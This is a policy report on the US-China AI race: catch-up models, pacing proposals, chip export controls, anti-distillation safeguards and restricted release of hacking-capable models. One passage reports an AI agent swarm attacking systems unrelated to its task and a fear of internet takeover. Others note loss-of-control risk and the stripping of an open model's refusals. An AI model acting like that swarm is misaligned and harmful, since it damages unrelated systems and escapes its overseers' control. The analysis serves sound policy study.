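Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, regardless of who reached it first. In the data that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Private methods and shared progress contributed about equally, so even proprietary techniques helped spread capability by making small models better.

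Companies also constantly learn each other's methods, which is partly why AI Futures Project expects the United States to stay ahead by only three to six months through 2028. Very strict security would slow the leader as well, since many researchers would quit if they had to work in isolation on a military base.

The project also expects a short lag because national totals exaggerate the leader's advantage in compute. Many companies share the American supply of advanced chips. In the project's scenario, the leading American developer has 15–20% of the world's supply and a single Chinese national project has 10%, so the leader's advantage is at most two to one.

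The forecast also depends on the pace of progress. AI Futures Project thinks China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s, because it would have had time to overcome its chip shortage. A slower pace therefore gives followers time both to copy the last breakthrough and to build the factories, power stations and workforce they need to compete for the next one.

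Finally, research feedback may speed up progress only temporarily. If AI improves only some parts of training, progress slows once the other parts account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts, and expect them mainly where results are easy to check, as when AI speeds up the code that runs on chips. A follower could use the slowdown to catch up.

This pattern fits the history that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era and others then work out what it did. But that history is a weaker guide when the leader's unreleased models do much of its research.

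### Evidence that would settle it

There is good evidence that a leader's advantage erodes at fixed levels of capability, and efficiency gains should keep making those levels cheaper to reach whether or not the lead at the frontier grows. It is unclear whether the leader's advantage is growing on measures with no maximum score. Saturated benchmarks cannot be used to find out, because their scores converge whether or not it is growing.

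A better indicator is the lag divided by the time horizon's doubling time. With a lag of four to eight months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, followers are now 1.1 to 2.2 doublings behind. The lead is eroding if that number falls over several years and compounding if it rises, even if the lag in months stays the same. The calculation should include unreleased models, since a compounding lead would probably appear inside companies first.

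Evidence about what caused a change would help predict whether it will last. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No public data exist on how much compute companies use to run AI for research. If each new model raised research productivity by more than the last one did, and the gains spread from easily checked code to the design of new architectures, a growth spurt would be a less likely explanation.

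Researchers also disagree about whether more compute makes better algorithms more valuable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign of this effect in historical data, but the later experiments with transformers did find it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test for it because too few frontier models had been trained with very different amounts of compute. Training models of several sizes, including large ones, with both old and new methods would show whether the advantage of the new methods keeps growing with scale.

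The next major change in how models work will provide another test. If the halving trend continues, open models will match the first leading model of the new kind in two or three months. If they take six months or more while frontier progress keeps speeding up, the case for a compounding lead will be much stronger.

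## How long a leader can afford to slow down

A leader that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up. How much time it can spare became a practical question in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many of the people building AI thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

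### What the companies propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

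Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators straight away. Agreements between companies are legally harder, because competitors that jointly slow down may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) gives companies legal advice on this.

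*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the details.

| Principle | What companies at or near the frontier would face |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training or internal use of a new frontier model, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government body or an approved third party, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
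| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next generation |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above a given capability without matching safety and security standards |

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun applying some of the principles to itself. It is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that the plan gives officials a kill switch over AI without specifying who would control the officials.

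On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, defined partly by perplexity. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants shared standards so that companies do not fall behind for being cautious.

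### How Washington and Beijing responded

The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, President Trump rejected government action to slow AI, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times read it as a plan to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had asked for both Chinese cooperation and continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while the United States was restricting China's access to compute.

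Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed on a line for reporting AI incidents, but not on a slowdown. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China had good reason to refuse. A slowdown binding both countries would preserve the United States' lead just as China was narrowing it and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States.

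The White House has been less hostile to oversight than to slowing down. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification methods now, which would make a later agreement possible without committing anyone to it.

### The premise behind the debate

Amodei's proposals rest on the claim that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow down by more than the lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes the passage in which Amodei makes this claim in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

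On the simplest reckoning, a delay subtracts directly from a lead, so a leader who is six months ahead and loses seven ends up a month behind. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. It would use up a much larger share of a company's lead over its American competitors, who are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company can therefore fall behind its American competitors long before the United States loses its lead over China, which is why both Amodei and OpenAI want rules that bind everyone.

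But subtraction gives the right answer only if the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down, and a follower that learns a lot from the leader will slow down too.

### How a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan worked out the effect in November 2026. In the model that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out, the leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B. The scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's speed is

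dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. The constant a sets its initial speed. The factor e^(γt) represents the effect of growing compute. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with its square root, so this factor doubles every year. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the help that researchers get from better AI, and it grows tenfold as F_B rises from 0 to 1.

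The last term is diffusion, Gan's name for everything the follower picks up from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between them (10.6% in the main example), so it is faster when the leader is further ahead and stops if the follower catches up.

The follower starts six months behind, a gap of about 0.058 on the scale. Diffusion then adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research about 0.0014, so 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

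Suppose, in a simplified model, that the leader is 6 points ahead and both sides gain 1 point a month, with the follower getting 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so its progress slows. After six months, when it would have caught up at its original pace, it is still 1.9 points behind and gaining only 0.45 points a month. It catches up after 12 months, by which time almost all its progress comes from its own research.

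If the follower's own research stays constant, its catch-up time is

catch-up time = lag × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

where s is the share of its progress that came from diffusion before the leader stopped.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 40% | 5.1 months | 7.7 months | 10.2 months |
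| 60% | 6.1 months | 9.2 months | 12.2 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 12.1 months | 16.1 months |

The top row of the table shows Amodei's subtraction. Easy copying makes a lead hard to extend, but it also makes the lead slower to lose. The more a follower depends on copying, the more it slows down when the leader does, so the leader can slow down for longer before the follower catches up.

The effect is stronger if the leader slows down without stopping. In the simple example, a leader at half speed still gains 0.5 points a month, more than the 0.2 the follower gains from its own research. The gap shrinks from 6 points and levels off at 2.25, so the follower never overtakes. A follower that gained 1 point a month entirely from its own research would catch up in 12 months. But with a gap of only 2.25 points, the leader could halt for only about seven months in a later emergency before the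 follower caught up.

### How far to trust the 12 months

Gan says the model's inputs are illustrative. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and the 81% is the share of diffusion that makes them consistent. The model therefore shows how much China would have to depend on American progress for the 12-month figure to be right. It does not show that China would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted.

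That dependence looks too high. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Estimates of China's actual share are several times larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between a leading laboratory in each. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate of about 16 to one between the top laboratories.

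Gan also tried followers with more compute and less diffusion, always starting six months behind. Matching those results to the published compute ratios gives a catch-up time of roughly seven to nine months, which would make Amodei's premise too pessimistic by only one to three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than its six-month lag because it would cover the same ground with more compute than the leader had at the time.

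ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work. The estimate covers other benefits of following besides distillation, such as buying older training data for a fraction of the price. But it rests partly on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiment with a small model.

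The effect of slowing down also depends on whether the leader delays building models or only delays releasing them. If American companies kept building but held each model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or even widen in that case, but expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the American lead. In Gan's equation, the follower learns from the leader's frontier whether or not anyone outside has seen it, so the equation leaves out this difference.

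A leader may also lose less time by slowing down than it seems, because working at full speed causes delays too. Parrack points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would affect the race by only 1% or 2%. That estimate does not cover a halt or a long waiting period for every new model.

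### When the leader slows down

In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 without restraint, but covers the second half of the scale in only about the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger of catastrophe, including loss of control, falls in those last months. Gan also assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race.

Gan tests a policy close to Amodei's speed limit, which makes researchers work with a model from some months earlier instead of the latest one. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader alone from 75% to 68%, but raises the combined chance from 80% to 87% when the follower is racing. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the combined chance to 97%. Both policies slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems and less knowledge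 of how to make them safe.

Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, the combined chance falls to 41%, partly because of the extra safety research. The exact figures mean little because they depend on assumed risks, but the reasoning behind them is more robust. It suggests that a leader should use its lead for safety work before progress is fastest, unless it can get the follower to slow down too.

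Amodei's waiting period could still be worthwhile, because it is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build another, and Gan's version leaves out the value of what they might find. The delay's effect would also be fairly mild. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research 9% more productive, as engineers' reports imply, then using a model 60 to 90 days older lowers productivity by about a fifth to a quarter at the current pace of progress.

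### Why an agreement to pause weakens with time

If both countries observe a pause, the follower doesn't close the gap while they continue safety research. In Gan's example, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, assuming that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the chance is still 79% even with the pause.

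Each country also has to trust that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can use more chips to close the same gap. A follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats from the first day, but only 5.74 months if it starts after two years. An inspection system that takes up to ten months to uncover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

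Gan uses game theory to find when the agreement to pause fails. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other never responds. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0) is then roughly 2.5, the same as if both pause. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of detection that high.

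| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, the fastest detection that both will pay for takes 18 months on average. They reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause. The capability gap has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

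Gan then changes one input at a time to see what moves the date.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
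| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Matching safety research makes the pause more valuable to both countries, so they will pay for more inspections and have less reason to cheat. Freezing compute would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, since compute growth is the only thing in the model that shortens it. But the same chips serve ordinary customers, so both countries would also give up a great deal of business.

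The result also depends on what each side expects from a race. In the main example, the two countries get equal shares of control if they race. If the leader would get 60% instead, the follower has less to gain from pausing, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. This resembles Beijing's complaint that pacing would lock in the American lead. When a government tells its voters it is winning, it also gives its rival a reason not to sign an agreement to slow down.

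These dates do not forecast how long a treaty would last, and Gan says no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and control. The model also assumes that passing the leader's frozen level is decisive for the follower. Yet if the follower cheated from the first day and nobody responded for 36 months, the leader would still finish first after restarting, because it has so much more compute. If finishing first is what counts, a much longer pause might be safe. The AI Futures Project's own plan for an agreement includes a five-year pause, which would need cheaper inspections, shared safety work or slower growth in compute to last.

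### Whether any lead is large enough

All these calculations assume that a government with a large enough lead would slow down, which Qian doubts. On a trip to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that the United States should tighten its controls on China first so that it could slow down later, but nobody could say how large the lead had to be. Qian concludes from the policies that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better".

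Qian blames this on arguments about other Chinese strengths rather than frontier capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies may have plenty of data on their own users, but Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and the most valuable training data is now specialised material that is not easy to get from raw data. Qian concludes that most of these supposed advantages could not change who leads during a slowdown.

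By this argument, a growing lead might never produce a slowdown. If officials respond to a fear of losing rather than to a measured gap, a 12-month lead will seem as fragile as a six-month one, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason to postpone regulation. But Qian's critics may still be rational. Estimates of the lag range from about four months to eight, so an official who would accept a four-month delay with an eight-month lead, but not with a four-month lead, can't tell whether to accept it.

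The best reply to Qian is that a lost lead may be impossible to regain. Anthropic argues in a paper on the rivalry up to 2028 that the main task for democracies is to avoid wasting their advantage. If AI research compounds, a rival that catches up for even a few months might use its systems to pull ahead. Officials who want a larger lead would then be guarding against a permanent loss.

Parrack disputes that losing the lead would be permanent, because the United States would still have more chips. With 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, an American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. Starting from a tie, it would regain a six-month lead in just under seven months. With only twice the compute, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's scenario of a single Chinese national project, it would take more than 14 months. Both estimates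 leave out copying, which would slow the recovery. Parrack also warns that a lead matters little while a rival can steal the model weights, and counts time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

Whether a leader can win back the time it loses by slowing down depends on when it slows down. The American advantage in compute could easily make up for a six-week delay now. It might not make up for a six-month delay just before AI can run its own research, especially if China had by then built the chips it lacks. This is a reason to slow down earlier rather than wait for a larger lead.

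## Chip controls, model security and open release under each assumption

A leader that wants more time can also try to slow its followers. It can limit their access to chips, protect its models and methods from copying, or restrict a dangerous capability to a few users. A fourth policy is to accept that capabilities will spread and combine open release with stronger defences. All four depend on assumptions about how fast AI will progress and how easily breakthroughs can be copied, and most can do harm if those assumptions are wrong.

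### Chip export controls

Developers need large clusters of chips for pretraining, and more chips for reinforcement learning, for experiments that lead to better methods, and for serving the customers whose payments fund the next cluster. Export controls are based on the assumptions that a follower short of chips will fall behind in capability at these stages, and that it cannot make or rent replacements before the delay stops mattering.

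Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It says that most gains in AI have come from using more compute, that talent, data and clever algorithms are irrelevant without enough of it, and that better algorithms are "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If a new method triples what each chip achieves and both sides adopt it, a leader with nine times the follower's compute keeps the same relative advantage. The follower gains ground only with methods the leader lacks, and the experiments needed to find them also take chips.

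Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier supports this argument, although their data exclude reasoning models. Anthropic also cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony for a Senate subcommittee, that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American companies' chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one.

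These figures overstate China's shortage to date, because Chinese developers have not had to rely on Huawei. Anthropic notes that US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Companies can also get licences to ship certain chips to China under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), if the volume stays below half of what they ship to American customers. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips that they could not have imported.

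Anthropic thinks closing these loopholes and stopping distillation could give democracies a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028. It competes with the Chinese companies that would fall behind, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a security argument for it.

### The rule on rented chips

In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the US agency that runs export controls, confirmed that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But the controls covered shipments, so a company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Chinese companies hurried to reserve foreign capacity when they heard that a rule on such rentals was coming.

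The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) sets out its main terms. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

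A company within the limit could still train a model like the best open ones of late 2024, or run many small experiments. DeepSeek V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 750 similar chips could supply in just over five months. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 would take far longer.

Early reports suggest the rule matters to the companies it targets. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about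 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If its models come out three months behind, as Kimi K3's weights did, its lag averages six months if it releases every six months and nine months if it releases once a year. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other companies' models and smaller updates would come out in between.

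### How much of the delay comes from chips

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also estimates nine months, up from three to six. But it bases this on both harder distillation and scarcer chips, so the figure does not measure the effect of export controls alone.

The delay to GLM-5.5 shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Zhipu was already behind schedule by 26 November, a week after the rule took effect and almost three months before existing operators needed licences. The rule can therefore explain little of the delay up to then. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

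The measured gap could also have widened for reasons unrelated to either policy. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores, and Anthropic released a stronger model in November. Chan also told Congress that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips, so even without US export controls they would have trained smaller models than their American competitors.

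Chhabra asks where the competition would stand without controls. Nobody can observe that directly, but anti-distillation measures and limits on rented chips should affect different stages of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that anti-distillation measures mainly affect post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on rented chips affect the pretraining of flagships. If the smaller releases keep improving on schedule through 2027 while K4 and its equivalents are delayed, the chip limits are the more likely cause.

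### Objections to chip controls

A chip shortage gives followers a reason to get more out of each chip. Chan describes Chinese models that use only some of their parameters for each token, or store numbers less precisely to save memory. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November on an existing base of 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, Zhipu has made up for part of its shortage without more chips. But American developers can adopt the techniques Chinese companies publish, so these efficiency gains often help both sides.

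China may also replace the missing chips with its own. According to Chan, domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. The main constraint is manufacturing, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. They make chips on older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects.

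Making chips is also easier than training a frontier model on them. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei hardware. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, and China to become less vulnerable to outside controls later.

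The value of chip controls depends heavily on the pace of AI progress, because an extra month of lag matters more when capability grows quickly. If the most important advances come before about 2030, China's future chip industry will arrive too late to affect them. If progress slows, the advantage from controls is worth little, and they give China a reason to build an industry that will later compete with Nvidia. Even then, controls limit how many copies of a model China can run, which still matters when anyone can reproduce the model.

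### Protecting outputs, weights and methods

Security policies are based on the assumptions that followers advance largely by training on the leader's model outputs, stealing its weights or obtaining its unpublished methods, and that they could not soon develop equivalents on their own.

Anthropic has provided most of the evidence on distillation. By September 2026 it had linked almost 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns. In October it said distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning is the most valuable part because it shows a weaker model how to reach an answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes methods including a two-stage classifier that blocks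 extraction attempts, limits on moving reasoning between accounts, and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by turning this traffic away.

A 99% reduction may still leave enough exchanges to be useful. If the exchanges fell in proportion, 2 million of the 200 million would remain, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to give a small model strong reasoning skills. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to detect. The reports from inside Zhipu and Moonshot are better evidence that the safeguards work, because people familiar with both companies say the safeguards have slowed development.

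However, followers can switch to distilling a different model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected its efforts to the new model within 24 hours. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to exploit. One company's defences therefore achieve much less if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker defences.

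Anthropic also limits how much its public models can help others build frontier AI. Willison (2026) quotes the documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that make Claude less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. If AI research compounds, a follower may gain more from access to a leader's model than from copying the model's answers. The measures can also hurt honest users, since an engineer who gets a poor answer may not know that Anthropic has limited the model.

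### When secrecy buys time

Even perfect security cannot stop rivals from discovering a method for themselves. Suppose a secret would leak after 12 months on average, and some rival would discover the method independently after 24. If either event can happen at any time with constant probability, the secret lasts

1 / (1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months

on average. Preventing every leak would extend this to 24 months. If a rival would discover the method after only four months, the secret lasts three months with leaks and four without them, so perfect security gains just one month.

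Rivals can discover a method quickly even if it is hard to find. If six rivals work independently and each would need 24 months on average, the first succeeds after four months on average. Secrecy is therefore most valuable when few others have the chips and staff to attempt the same thing, or when they do not know it is possible.

Neither condition held for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two companies refuted on the same day. Secrecy worked somewhat better for o1, which DeepSeek matched in about four months. OpenAI might have kept its advantage longer by hiding the model as well as the method, but then it could not have sold the model.

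If rivals are making their own discoveries, a leader that relies on secrecy will overestimate its lead. Secrecy also reduces its sales and weakens outside scrutiny, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. The case for protecting model weights depends less on whether rivals can make the same discoveries. A criminal group that could never train a frontier model could use a stolen one, so protecting the weights is worthwhile even when China could build an equivalent.

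### Restricted release and the time it gives defenders

A company that has built a model with a dangerous skill can let a few vetted organisations use it before anyone else. This assumes that the skill will eventually reach attackers, that this will take some months, and that defenders can use those months to reduce the damage. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. The preparation time ends when the first follower makes a comparable model available without effective safeguards. If the leader spends time on internal testing before giving defenders access, they have less time to prepare.

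The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine them into a complete one, more than its ability to find flaws. Defenders made good use of the model at first. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

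Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* stresses, and they spread at different speeds. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that it already matched Mythos at finding bugs and that restricting Mythos had failed. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.3 later closed the gap in exploitation. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of Anthropic's own tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

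Restriction therefore gave defenders about two months before an open model was similarly good at finding flaws, and almost five before one could exploit them as well. Zhipu added a little time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Followers may take longer to match skills that combine many steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks in a test by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security, Irregular had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier. Barry gives a shorter lag, six to seven months, for hacking in general.

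Five months is a short time for defenders to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every six weeks, 40% are still exposed after eight weeks and 10% after 20 weeks. A modest reduction in the followers' lag can therefore leave several times as many machines open to attack.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome, to build a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. An organisation that installs updates slowly could be less safe after a burst of repairs than before it, at least for a while.

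If a rival already offers an equivalent model, restricting access does little except keep a good tool from defenders outside the vetted group. Hospitals and small companies are the most likely to be left out, and they often have the oldest software. If the lag is longer than expected, the main drawback of restriction is that useful capabilities reach the public late. Anthropic reduced this drawback in June by releasing Fable 5, a model of similar ability with filters for requests about hacking, biology and distillation, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes.

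### The case for open release and resilience

Supporters of open release argue that other developers soon match whatever one developer withholds. According to SecureWorld, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, have both argued that restricting American models does not slow proliferation unless there is also a plan for the open equivalents that adversaries will build. On this view, a government should focus on resilience by repairing software, securing hospitals and power grids, and making good defensive tools widely available.

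Open release can contribute to resilience. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential code to a supplier, and the developer cannot later withdraw or change that copy. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot argues open models help more organisations inspect their software, including older systems that get little attention.

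The opposing argument is that open release is itself a major reason copying is easy. A rival laboratory may be able to reproduce a model in six months, but a criminal group or a small state may never be able to. Publishing the weights gives all of them the capability at once. Small groups had to wait 23 months for an open equivalent of GPT-3. If nobody had published one, they would have had to wait until training became cheap enough for them.

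Safeguards do not solve this problem once people have the weights. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can damage a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. They recommend using a risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model, since a developer cannot recall an openly released model that proves dangerous.

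Both arguments can be right about different releases. Publishing an open model adds little danger if an equally capable one already exists, but the first open model with a new dangerous skill adds a great deal, because it ends the preparation period for everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judges that GLM-5.3 gave both sides of the debate some credibility. The release showed that withholding Mythos had not kept the skill from a competitor for long, and it also made the skill available to anyone with the hardware.

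### Moonshot's attempt at a middle course

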